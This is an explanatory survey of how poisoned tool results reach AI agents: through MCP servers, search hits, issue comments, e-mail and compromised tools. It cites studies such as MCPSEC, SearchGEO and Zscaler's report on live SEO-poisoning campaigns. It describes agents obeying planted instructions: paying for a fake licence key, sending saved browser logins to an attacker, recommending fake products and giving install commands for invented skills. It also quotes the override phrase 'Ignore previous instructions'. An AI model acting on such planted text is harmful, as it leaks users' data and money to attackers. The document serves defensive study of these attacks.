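# Where poisoned tool results come from: search hits, files, API text and compromised tools

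## What a tool result is and why an agent can be misled by one

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads what they return until it has finished a task. A tool is any program the agent can call, such as a web search, a file reader, an e-mail client or a company database. A tool result is the text or data the tool returns. It is added to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before its next step, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far.

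Agents depend on tool results because a model alone has only what it learned in training. Current prices, new e-mail and customer records have to come from outside, and strangers wrote much of that material. A tool result is poisoned when an attacker has chosen all or part of its content. An agent that relies on a poisoned result may give its user a wrong answer or send money, files or messages where the attacker wants them.

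### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a coat on a walk in New York. The application sends the model the question, the application's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model has no current weather data, so it outputs a structured request naming the tool get_weather and one argument, "New York". A program runs the lookup. In the sample exchange in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reference page for a standard explained in the next part of this section, the reply is a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, plus a flag showing that no error occurred. The application adds that text to the context and runs the model again, and the model answers that the user can leave the coat at home.

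*How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a process in which the model requests a tool call, other software runs it, and the result comes back in a labelled block inside a user message. Usually the developer's program runs the tool, so it can inspect the result before the model sees it. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the whole cycle. The model may search, read the hits and search again before the developer's program receives anything, so that program can't screen the hits before the model reads them.

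A tool result also stays in the agent's prompt after the step that fetched it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends each tool's output to the existing prompt, leaving the earlier text unchanged, and queries the model again. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and the history carries over when the user sends another message. Codex condenses that history only when it grows too long. A poisoned result that arrives early can therefore influence many later decisions.

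He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents, put the loop into two lines:

$$H_t = (T_u,\; A_{1:t-1},\; O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the context at step $t$, which consists of the user's task $T_u$, all earlier actions $A$ and all earlier observations $O$ (the tool results). The model $\pi$ draws its next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the context. An attacker who can alter one tool result replaces $O_t$ with a poisoned version $O'_t$. The next context becomes $H'_{t+1}$, and the unchanged model draws its next action based on that context. The attack succeeds if the resulting actions accomplish the attacker's task, whether or not they also accomplish the user's.

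Some newer designs keep most tool output out of the model's context. The model writes a single program that calls the tools in a separate environment, and only the program's final output comes back. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that this saves a great deal of text and time, but that tool results can still mislead the model. Tool output can feed into running code, and the model uses error messages from failed runs to write its next attempt, so an attacker who controls those messages can influence the code.

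### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a custom connection for each tool they wanted an agent to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives agents and tools a common message format. The application the user runs, called the host, connects to MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a set of tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an exchange into three phases. First, when the user registers a server, the host collects the name, plain-language description and expected inputs of each of its tools. These descriptions also enter the model's context, so they are an attack route of their own. Second, when a task calls for a tool, the model chooses one and the host sends the request. Third, the server carries out the request, typically by reading an outside source, and returns a free-form result, which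 can include text, images, audio, links or whole files.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Zhang and colleagues counted 18,770 active servers in the official registry. For 3,007 of these, they found neither a released package nor a link to source code, so an outsider cannot check what those servers do with the data they fetch.

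The Model Context Protocol's tool specification requires servers to sanitize their outputs and recommends that host applications validate results before passing them to the model. The protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, according to its overview, so compliance is up to whoever builds each server or application. Zhang and colleagues examined tools from 20 widely deployed servers and found that 132 tools, or 92.3% of those checked for sanitization, passed outside data into the context unsanitized.

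### Why a model can take data for an instruction

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe how outside text can take over a model that reads it for someone else. Security researchers already knew about prompt injection, in which typed text overrides a chatbot's instructions, but they had assumed that the attacker was the user typing it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or documents, an attacker can put instructions in those and wait for the application to read them. They called this indirect prompt injection, and compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running arbitrary code. They demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page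 that the user could not see was enough to change the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers planted the text themselves, so the demonstrations showed that the attack worked but not how often anyone was using it.

Mixing data with commands is an old engineering fault. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces it back to the telephone network, where control signals once travelled on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the receiver. A later system fixed this by sending the signals down a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by submitting the command and the user's text separately, so the database can never execute the text.

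Language models have no such second channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no distinction at this level between instructions and data. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The model may do so because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line reach it as one text. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

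Developers label each part of the context as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to use tool text as information and take commands from the user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels matter to the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the trace that the label leaves. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. In all four open models tested, the classifier still put the probability that the words came from the user at 76–88%, and never put the probability of a tool above 20%, because the models were going by how the text sounded instead of its label.

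The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 laboratory trials, researchers hid a command to upload a private file in a web page and varied the wording around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as the user's voice and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

These results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Even without the boundary, models can resist some attacks. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary hidden commands succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. They attribute this resistance to models having learned to recognise common attacks. Results from He and colleagues fit that explanation. Many defences that stopped nearly all attacks with stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" gave limited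 protection once the attacker presented the request as part of a routine workflow. Learned recognition can help a lot in practice, but an attacker can get around it with new wording, which is not true of a parameterised query.

### Orders and false facts

In the weather lookup example, an attacker who controls the reply could add a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's calendar to a stranger. This attack works only if the model follows an instruction it should have treated as data. The attacker could also change the temperature from 72°F to 27°F, leading the assistant to recommend a winter coat. A filter that searches tool results for suspicious instructions would miss this change because the altered reply contains no instructions.

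He and colleagues further divide orders by the tools they need. Some need a tool that the user's task does not, as when an agent that should only summarise e-mail makes a payment. Others change a tool call that the task already needs, for instance by altering the text that the agent was going to publish. The second kind is harder to stop because removing unneeded tools does not help.

False facts are harder still, because tool results are meant to supply facts. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a web page and e-mail Alice if it is in English, and Bob if it is not. The page is supposed to settle who gets the message, so whoever writes it can choose between Alice and Bob without giving any order, though they would need one to make the agent write to a third person. The researchers' defence checks whether the user's request or the outside text is driving an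 action. They explicitly leave out cases where the user has handed the decision over entirely, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". They also leave out attacks that only produce text, such as a slanted review of a scientific paper.

There is less direct evidence on false facts than on planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues noted that early search chatbots made factual mistakes, confused trusted and untrusted sources, and cited one another's errors, all with no attacker involved. A deliberate falsehood would probably get through too, but we can't estimate how often from accidental errors.

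Some attacks fall in between. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied a seller who can write only the text attached to its own product. In that text, the seller gave the agent general directions to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The facts about the product stayed true, and the seller knew nothing about the user, so the agent supplied the personal reasons itself. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of cases in which the user chose the seller's product rose by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played the users, so these figures are weak evidence of how real shoppers would respond. The agent's behavior in these cases still looks like ordinary advice, and a user would have trouble telling that anyone had interfered with it.

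### Where the attacker can stand

An attacker can get text into a tool result from three positions. In the least demanding, the attacker writes content that a legitimate tool will fetch, such as a web page, a shared document or an e-mail. Zhang and colleagues assume this position throughout their study, with a benign user and a benign MCP server that returns content without sanitizing it. Whether the attack can work then depends on who can write to the source and how much of the attacker's text reaches the agent.

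The attacker can also control the tool, by publishing a malicious one or taking over one that people already trust. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that leak personal data, treats an attacker who can define a malicious tool as stronger than one who can only influence what the agent reads. That seems right, since the owner of a tool decides everything it returns and doesn't first have to get the agent to notice a page.

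The remaining position for an attacker is between the tool and the model, where they could alter an uncompromised tool's result before the model reads it. Ordinary software makes this possible. Bolin mentions that users can set the address to which Codex sends its prompts, and that any service with the right interface will work. Bolin presents this as a convenience, but the service's operator receives the whole prompt, including tool results, and could edit it before passing it to a model. MCP also allows proxies that combine tools from several servers and sit between those servers and the host.

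A poisoned tool result reaches a user who has done nothing wrong, whereas in an attack typed by the user, the user is the attacker. It also leaves the model unchanged and affects only the runs in which the agent reads it, unlike poisoned training data, which changes the model itself. Greshake and colleagues observed that indirect injection takes less skill and money than tampering with a model.

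## How an outsider's text travels from its source to the model

An attacker who plants text in a web page or a comment has no further hand in what happens to it. Ordinary software carries the text the rest of the way to the model, or loses it on the journey. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Arizona State University, reduce that journey to one line:

$$s \in \mathcal{S} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{MCP tool} \;\longrightarrow\; k \in \mathcal{K}$$

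$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of outside sources that a tool may read, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the model's context. The arrows stand for routine processing. A tool may fetch a page, store a copy, pick out a few fields and reformat them, and any of these steps can accidentally destroy the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues built a program, MCPSEC, that reads only a tool's name, description and expected inputs, infers the likely steps, and predicts whether an attacker's instruction could still reach the model.

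### Source and medium

The source of a poisoned result is the place where the attacker writes, and the medium is the uncompromised service that carries the text from there to the tool. With a search engine, the attacker publishes a page, the engine indexes it like any other, and an agent that searches for the right words receives part of it. Because the attacker never touches the engine's computers, strong security at the search company does not protect the agent from that page.

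In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker may publish something openly, post through an ordinary account on a site that requires a login, or tamper with something upstream that the user or the tool later downloads. A file in a copied code repository counts as attacker-controlled if an outsider could influence its contents, even though it sits on the user's own disk. Some sources accept text from outsiders by design. Sellers on a marketplace normally describe their own goods, so the seller in the shopping study by Wang and colleagues did not need to break into anything.

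Some sources are easy to miss because they fill a minor field in a reply that looks like the service's own. On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, a tool that merges a proposed change also returns the proposal's title, and a tool that looks up a user returns that person's biography, both of which strangers write. Zhang and colleagues found another case in a server for the workplace chat service Slack. An attacker puts instructions in the description of a user group. When a colleague asks an agent to rename the group, the tool may return the updated record with the old description still in it. So a tool meant to change data can also let an outsider's text in. The researchers confirmed this path by reading the code but did not test it, because that requires a paid workspace and special permissions.

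In the last step, from tool to context, many agents simply paste the tool's output into the next prompt after a phrase such as "Tool said", according to *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026).

### Four conditions

Zhang and colleagues test each path against four conditions:

- **Fidelity** is how much of the attacker's wording survives. It is high when the tool returns the text word for word and low when the tool summarises it or reduces it to a few fields.
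- **Access** is what the attacker needs in order to write to the source. The risk is high when anyone can write there without logging in, medium when the attacker needs an account or a role on the platform, and low when the attacker would need to be on the victim's own machine.
- **Expressiveness** is whether the output can state an instruction at all. Free text can. An ID, a hash (a fixed-length code computed from data) or a choice from a short fixed list has almost no room for one.
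- **Sanitization** is whether anything removes or blocks suspicious text before the tool returns it.

A tool is vulnerable if at least one path $p$ through it meets all four:

$$\exists\, p:\ \text{fidelity}(p) \wedge \text{access}(p) \wedge \text{expressiveness}(p) \wedge \neg\,\text{sanitization}(p)$$

In practice the conditions are matters of degree. MCPSEC rated fidelity low for 27.1% of the tools whose attack scenarios still looked plausible after human reviewers had read the code, so a summary can evidently preserve enough of an instruction to matter. Among tools with implausible scenarios, 88.0% had low fidelity ratings. Expressiveness separated the two groups about as well, with low ratings for 14.6% of the plausible group and 68.0% of the implausible one. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in agent systems, also rates outside tools as riskier when they return less structured content.

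### A bank balance and a thread of comments

Zhang and colleagues contrast a tool that returns a numeric account balance with one that returns issue comments word for word. An issue is a discussion thread in a software project, usually about a bug.

| | Account balance | Issue comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Low: the bank computes a figure from its records | High: the tool returns each comment as written |
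| Access | A stranger can pay money in, but cannot write text | Anyone with an account can comment on most public projects |
| Expressiveness | Low: digits only | High: free text |
| Sanitization | Makes no difference to orders | Depends on the server |
| Can it carry an order? | No | Yes, unless a filter stops it |
| Can it carry a false value? | Yes | Yes |

The balance tool does not meet the fidelity and expressiveness conditions, so it is safe from planted instructions even without a filter. Its safety depends on exactly what it returns. If a developer adds recent transactions to the reply, the reply will also include the message attached to each payment, which the sender wrote. The tool would then meet the conditions, even though its name and purpose had barely changed.

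The comment tool easily meets the fidelity and expressiveness conditions. Its access is rated only medium under the study's definitions because the attacker needs an account. That probably understates the risk, since a GitHub account is free and takes minutes to open.

The remaining condition is sanitization. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server now strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and proposed changes before the model sees them. This removes text that a person reading the page could not see, but it leaves visible instructions in place, and a busy project owner may not read those before an agent does. The study's definitions list filtering and escaping (marking special characters so that software treats them as plain text) as examples of effective sanitization, which seems too generous for a filter of this kind.

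GitHub's server also has an optional lockdown mode. In public projects, it drops comments from people who lack permission to change the project's code, and it returns an error if the agent requests an issue that such a person opened. This is a much stronger barrier, but the agent can no longer read bug reports from the public, which may be why someone connected it to GitHub.

The barrier can also have bugs. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode that made the server remember one user's view of a project and reuse it for other users. The server could then judge a stranger's text safe and pass it to the model. If the first user's login expired, the safety check failed with errors for everyone until someone restarted the server.

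### A number can still lie

The four conditions test whether a tool can carry an order, but not whether an outsider can change the answer. A stranger can raise an account balance by paying money in, and an agent that bases decisions on the balance will act on the new figure. The effect is larger when many outsiders contribute to one number. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of shopping agents, assumes an attacker who can influence product reviews and their ratings but doesn't control the shop's own systems. A tool that returned only an average rating of 4.8 would look safe on expressiveness, even if fake reviewers had produced that rating.

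Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured how false tool results affect agents. They asked agents questions about small data tables, such as which shop had the highest revenue. A program between the tool and the agent altered the result of a successful call, for example by listing the right amount under the wrong shop, but left the table itself unchanged. The altered result contained no instruction or error message. On 118 tasks with a GPT model in three common agent frameworks, the success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

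The agents could have caught the error by rereading the table. When the program altered only one result, running the agent a second time recovered many correct answers. When it could also alter later results, some agents checked, received another false value and adopted the wrong answer. The experimenters controlled the tool's replies directly, so they had more control than someone who can only write to a source. The results show how much damage a false value can do, but not how often an outsider could insert one.

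Free text can also imitate a trusted value. An e-mail tool might return the sender's address, which the mail service fills in, next to the body, which the sender writes. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote body text that looked like a separate message from someone else. The mail program still treated it as body text, but models often took it for a real separate message. With results in JSON, a common data format, the attack worked in 31.3–43.3% of trials across six models. It sometimes worked even after the tool had escaped the special characters, which is another reason to doubt that escaping is effective sanitization.

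Choi and colleagues also tested agents with defences against planted instructions. Against these agents, ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while the disguised data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. In demonstrations on real coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, a comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer led the agent to run the attacker's commands. The agent was still doing what its user asked, but it was wrong about who wrote the comment.

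### What the Arizona State study measured

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many popular tools have an open path. They took the 100 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars, removed duplicates and dead projects, and drew 20 at random from the remaining 86. Service providers themselves maintain 12 of the 20. The researchers sampled ten tools from each server, or all of them if it had fewer, for a total of 177.

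| Group | What the tools read | Servers | Tools offered | Tools sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and document retrieval | Public pages, search results, papers | 6 | 47 | 43 |
| Browser control | Live web pages | 4 | 117 | 36 |
| Workplace collaboration | Text by other users, behind a login | 7 | 388 | 69 |
| Cloud and infrastructure | Logs, registries, project data | 3 | 60 | 29 |

MCPSEC, running on the model GPT-5.4, flagged 143 of the 177 tools. Human reviewers then read the source code of those 143 and found that 132 (92.3%) had no sanitization, 5 had some, and 6 had effective sanitization. The 92.3% applies only to the flagged tools, because the reviewers did not read the other 34 for this purpose. Depending on those 34, the share of all 177 tools with no sanitization could be anywhere from 74.6% to 93.8%.

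A tool without a filter may not be vulnerable. After reading the code, the reviewers judged 35 of the 143 attack scenarios implausible and 3 only partly plausible. In 24 of these 38 cases, the tool reduced outside content to things like identifiers, counts or status codes. Deliberate filtering accounted for only 6 of the cases. Most of this protection was a side effect of what the tools were built to do, and a developer could remove it without noticing by making a tool's replies more informative.

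To confirm vulnerabilities, the researchers planted a harmless string of characters in a source they controlled, such as an issue or a message, and checked whether the tool returned it. They then replaced the string with an injected instruction, inside a copy of the server running on their own computers, and checked whether the instruction reached the output in usable form. They never put attack text on a public service where a stranger's agent might read it. They confirmed 95 of the 177 tools as vulnerable.

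That number is a minimum, since the researchers do not call the other 82 tools safe. Some return no outside content, but others needed a subscription the researchers did not have, or would have forced them to publish or delete things other people could see. The researchers also do not break the 95 down by group, so the study cannot show whether search tools are worse than, say, collaboration tools.

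A simpler AI agent working from the same descriptions missed 14 of the 95 vulnerable tools, 12 of them in the collaboration group. It treated actions such as merging a proposed change as trusted interactions with the platform and did not check who wrote each field in the reply. People may overlook the danger in the same kind of tool.

MCPSEC itself found 94 of the 95, at an average cost of $1.65 per server, but it flagged 81% of all the tools, and flagging every tool would have found all 95. It is useful as a cheap first check that shows people where to look.

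Such a check matters most when outsiders can't read the code. The official registry has 3,007 servers without public code (16.0% of the total), and 1,210 servers require credentials to connect. For such servers, outsiders may have only the descriptions, which are poor evidence of what a tool returns. When MCPSEC and human reviewers both had only the descriptions, they agreed on expressiveness 86.7% of the time, but agreement fell to 62.9% once the reviewers had seen the code. The Model Context Protocol specification lets servers declare their output format, which would help, but doesn't require it. All 20 servers in the study were popular and open-source, so its agreement rates may not hold for closed or obscure ones.

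### What counts as a vulnerable tool

Zhang and colleagues call a tool vulnerable if an outsider's instructions can reach the model through it in usable form, even if no model obeys them. They reason that obedience varies a great deal with the attacker's wording and the model, while every successful attack needs an open path to the model. A verdict based on the path remains valid when a company releases a better model, and it gives the server's developer something specific to fix.

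The count of 95 treats every open path alike, however often an attack through it would work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company sees against ChatGPT try to make the assistant send private information to someone else, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. The same post describes a 2025 e-mail attack that outside researchers reported to the company and that worked in 50% of tests. An open path can therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on the model and the wording.

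The path studied by Zhang and colleagues ends when the text enters the context, so it leaves out what the agent could do if it obeyed. In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an agent capability that can be misused, such as sending data to a third party. Microsoft (2025) treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. By this standard, the same comment-reading tool could be harmless in an agent that only writes summaries and vulnerable in one that can also send e-mail.

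A single server can both deliver the planted text and provide the tool that carries out the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a server that lets an agent control the Chrome browser, using fake login data and a model running on their own computers. When asked to summarise a page containing a planted instruction, the agent followed the instruction, used the server's script-running tool to read the saved logins, and sent them to another computer.

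People also disagree about who should fix an open path. Invariant Labs, a security company that demonstrated an attack through GitHub's server, wrote that the server's code was not at fault and that the problem had to be solved in the agent system as a whole. The Model Context Protocol, however, requires servers to sanitize their outputs. A comment reader probably can't fully follow that rule, because its job is to return what strangers wrote. By the path standard, such a tool will probably remain vulnerable as long as it works properly. The 95 are therefore better understood as tools through which an outsider can send text to the model than as programming mistakes.

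Conventional records of software flaws mostly leave these paths out. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) analyses 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and 27 of them are command injections, where the danger is unsafe input to a tool that then runs as a command on the server. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats injection through tool outputs as a separate class from the catalogued flaws it counts, although it attributes both to a failure to check data passing through tools. GitHub's lockdown bug did get a catalogue number, because the server was supposed to keep strangers' text out and failed to. A server that was never meant to keep that text out could let in far more of it without being catalogued.

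## Search results: getting a malicious page in front of the agent

A malicious web page reaches an agent through search only if it ranks high enough for the agent to see it, and it then has to influence the model that reads it. Researchers have often measured how well such pages influence models, but they have hardly studied whether the pages would rank high enough to be seen.

### What a search tool returns

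*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a search result as four fields: the address, the title, the snippet (the short summary shown beneath the title) and, where the tool can extract it, the text of the page. The publisher controls almost everything in those fields. Even the snippet may come from a description that the publisher wrote for search engines. The search company mainly decides which pages appear and in what order.

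Search tools differ in how much they return. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with a tool that returned five results with page text, each cut to 2,000 tokens. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a search that returned only titles, URLs and dates, so the agent had to call another tool to read a page.

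Search snippets can take up most of what an agent reads. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tested several agents on a set of hard research questions and found that snippets filled 66–85% of the context, while opened pages filled 2–16%. An attacker can therefore get some text from a malicious page in front of the model even if the agent never opens the page.

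### One question, many queries

An agent writes its own search queries, often several for one question, whereas a person usually types one and looks through the list. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes an experiment, describes the usual loop, in which the agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, reads some of the results and decides what to look up next. In the study of hard research questions, the most accurate agent took 10.6 rounds with 1.87 queries in each, or about 20 queries per question. Three others took 27–32 rounds of about one query each. Everyday questions take fewer, and the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged between 1.2 and 4.9 searches.

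The attacker can't see these queries and can only guess their topic. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who targets a cluster of queries, made up of the obvious one and the follow-ups an agent is likely to write. A longer search gives the attacker's page more chances to appear, but also gives the agent more chances to find a page that contradicts it. The pages an agent reads early also affect what it looks for later, and *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies planted documents that redirect a long research task in this way.

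### How SEO poisoning wins a place

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means adjusting a page so that search engines rank it higher. SEO poisoning applies the same methods to a malicious page. The attacker picks queries victims are likely to make, fills the page's title, description and text with matching words, and adds metadata that misdescribes the site.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes two live campaigns that combined SEO poisoning with hidden instructions for AI agents (covered by Paganini on 6 July 2026 in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*). In one, a site posed as documentation for a fake Python library called requests-secure-v2. Its hidden code repeated phrases that a developer or coding agent might search for when an installation fails, including "API Reference" and "Fix FatalError",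 according to SC Media. The site probably had little competition in searches for the library's name, since honest sites have little reason to mention a library that doesn't exist. The same attacker had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites, which may be how an agent would come to look for such a library.

The page claimed that a missing licence key was causing an error and that a $3 developer key would fix it. It put this offer in metadata for search engines and in text placed off the edge of the screen, where a program reading the page's code would find it but a person would not see it. It also had a card payment link and code for sending a small sum in cryptocurrency, and anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Human visitors saw the same demand for payment.

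To test whether the page would deceive agents, Zscaler built one that could browse and pay, with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign was real, but these payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox. The attacker's wallet had received money, though in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks it may have come from earlier attacks. The report gives no evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid.

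The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address with the right name but the wrong ending. Its hidden text labelled it the official site and included instructions for models to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login". Zscaler asked the 26 models which DeBank sites were trustworthy. Every model rejected the fake when the official site was among the pages supplied. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied with other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was supplied alone. The models were safer when they could compare the fake with the official site, but a search for a little-known product may not return the official site.

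A search result can also cost someone money even if it contains no instructions aimed at an agent. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable GitHub page found by search. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

Fake pages can also work on commercial chatbots when the aim is only to promote a product. In March 2026 a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread made-up expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, according to Bi and colleagues. This was a single demonstration by investigators, not criminals, but it worked on the live web.

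### Why most experiments assume the page has ranked

An attack through search has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{agent misled}) = P(\text{page appears}) \times P(\text{agent misled} \mid \text{page appears})$$

Most laboratory studies measure only the last factor. Chen and colleagues assume "placement success", meaning that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for any query in the attacker's cluster. In *EcoGEO* (2026), every list for a general query has nine real Google results and one invented result, always in fifth place. The percentages from such studies therefore apply only when the planted page appears in the results, and would overstate the risk of an ordinary search.

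Researchers work this way because pushing a fake page up the real rankings would mislead strangers, and live results change too much for others to repeat the test. Dong and colleagues also mention cost. Language models can write a plausible page for almost nothing, but the attacker still has to outrank other publishers under a formula that the search company keeps secret. Placement is therefore the main expense, and it grows with the number of pages the attacker needs in the list. Some attackers can avoid much of this cost by adding a comment to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) study this method in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

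There is little evidence on how hard it is for an attacker to get a page ranked. Dong and colleagues ran a large sample of user-like queries and found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. This shows that search engines let poor pages through, but not how hard it would be to take a particular position for a particular query. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that poisoned a commercial deep-research product from end to end.

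### SearchGEO: what persuades the model

Chen and colleagues built SearchGEO in 2026 to test which kinds of fake search results persuade a model. Its main part is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the search engine. For each task, the researchers stored a list of ten real Google results and replaced either the top one or the top three with fakes. The proxy always answered the agent's first search with that list. It also answered similar follow-up searches from stored results, and sent unrelated ones to the live search engine, which returned clean results.

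The test used 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each came with a checked reference answer and a made-up product or service that the attacker wanted the agent to recommend. The researchers ran 13 models on every question, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of fake result. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the final answer recommended the attacker's product, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". With clean results, no model recommended the product.

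| What the attacker faked | Entries replaced | Average success, 13 models | Highest for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the page | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false fact in the page | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Snippet that praises the product, on a page that never mentions it | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One official-looking source | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources of different types that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
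| An official-looking source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Across all six kinds, success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures weight every kind equally, but an attacker who knew the target ran on Gemini 3 Flash would choose three agreeing sources and succeed 72.7% of the time, provided the pages reached the agent. Claude's 0% comes from 264 attempts, so a true rate of about 1% would also fit.

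Hidden text had little effect, and what it said mattered more than the fact that it was hidden. Against Gemini 3 Flash, text hidden in the same parts of the page succeeded 2.3% of the time when it contained an instruction and 18.2% when it contained a false fact. Like Ye and colleagues, Chen and colleagues think that models have learned in training to recognise planted instructions, which does not help against false facts.

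Manipulated snippets worked almost as poorly as hidden instructions. In that test, however, the tool could normally also return the page text, which did not mention the product. An agent that read only snippets could not check them against the page.

The success rate also does not count partial influence. When the citation chain failed to win a recommendation, it still moved 15.0% of the answers towards the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

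GPT-5.4-mini, one of the tested models, judged all the answers. The researchers rechecked only a sample with a Claude model and found complete agreement.

### Why agreement works and repetition does not

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of fake sources for Gemini 3 Flash. Success rose from 39% to 55% to 77% as the number of distinct sources supporting the product went from one to two to three. It stayed about the same when they used one, two or three copies of the same official-looking source. Copies also take up places in the list, so the rise probably did not come only from pushing out honest pages. Placing the fakes at the top, middle or bottom of the list made little difference.

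A likely reason is that the model treats distinct sources as independent witnesses. Bayes' rule shows how much independent witnesses should count. If each source $s_i$ formed its view separately, the odds that a claim $C$ is true become

$$\frac{P(C \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(\neg C \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(s_i \mid C)}{P(s_i \mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose a good product is four times as likely as a bad one to get a favourable review. Three favourable reviews from independent reviewers then multiply the odds that the product is good by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If one person wrote all three, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds should rise by a factor of 4 at most. If that person was the seller, the odds should barely change.

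A model can easily recognise three copies of a page as one source, but three pages with different addresses, authors and styles look independent, and the search results contain little to show otherwise. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the difference they found between copies and distinct sources.

### When the recommendation is an install command

A bad recommendation usually needs a person to act on it, but Chen and colleagues also tested a case where the answer is nearly an action. They asked which skill to install in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, for ten sensitive jobs. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. Three fake sources all recommended a skill that the researchers had invented.

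GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in all ten cases and gave the exact command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Across three skill collections with six jobs each, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 fakes, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

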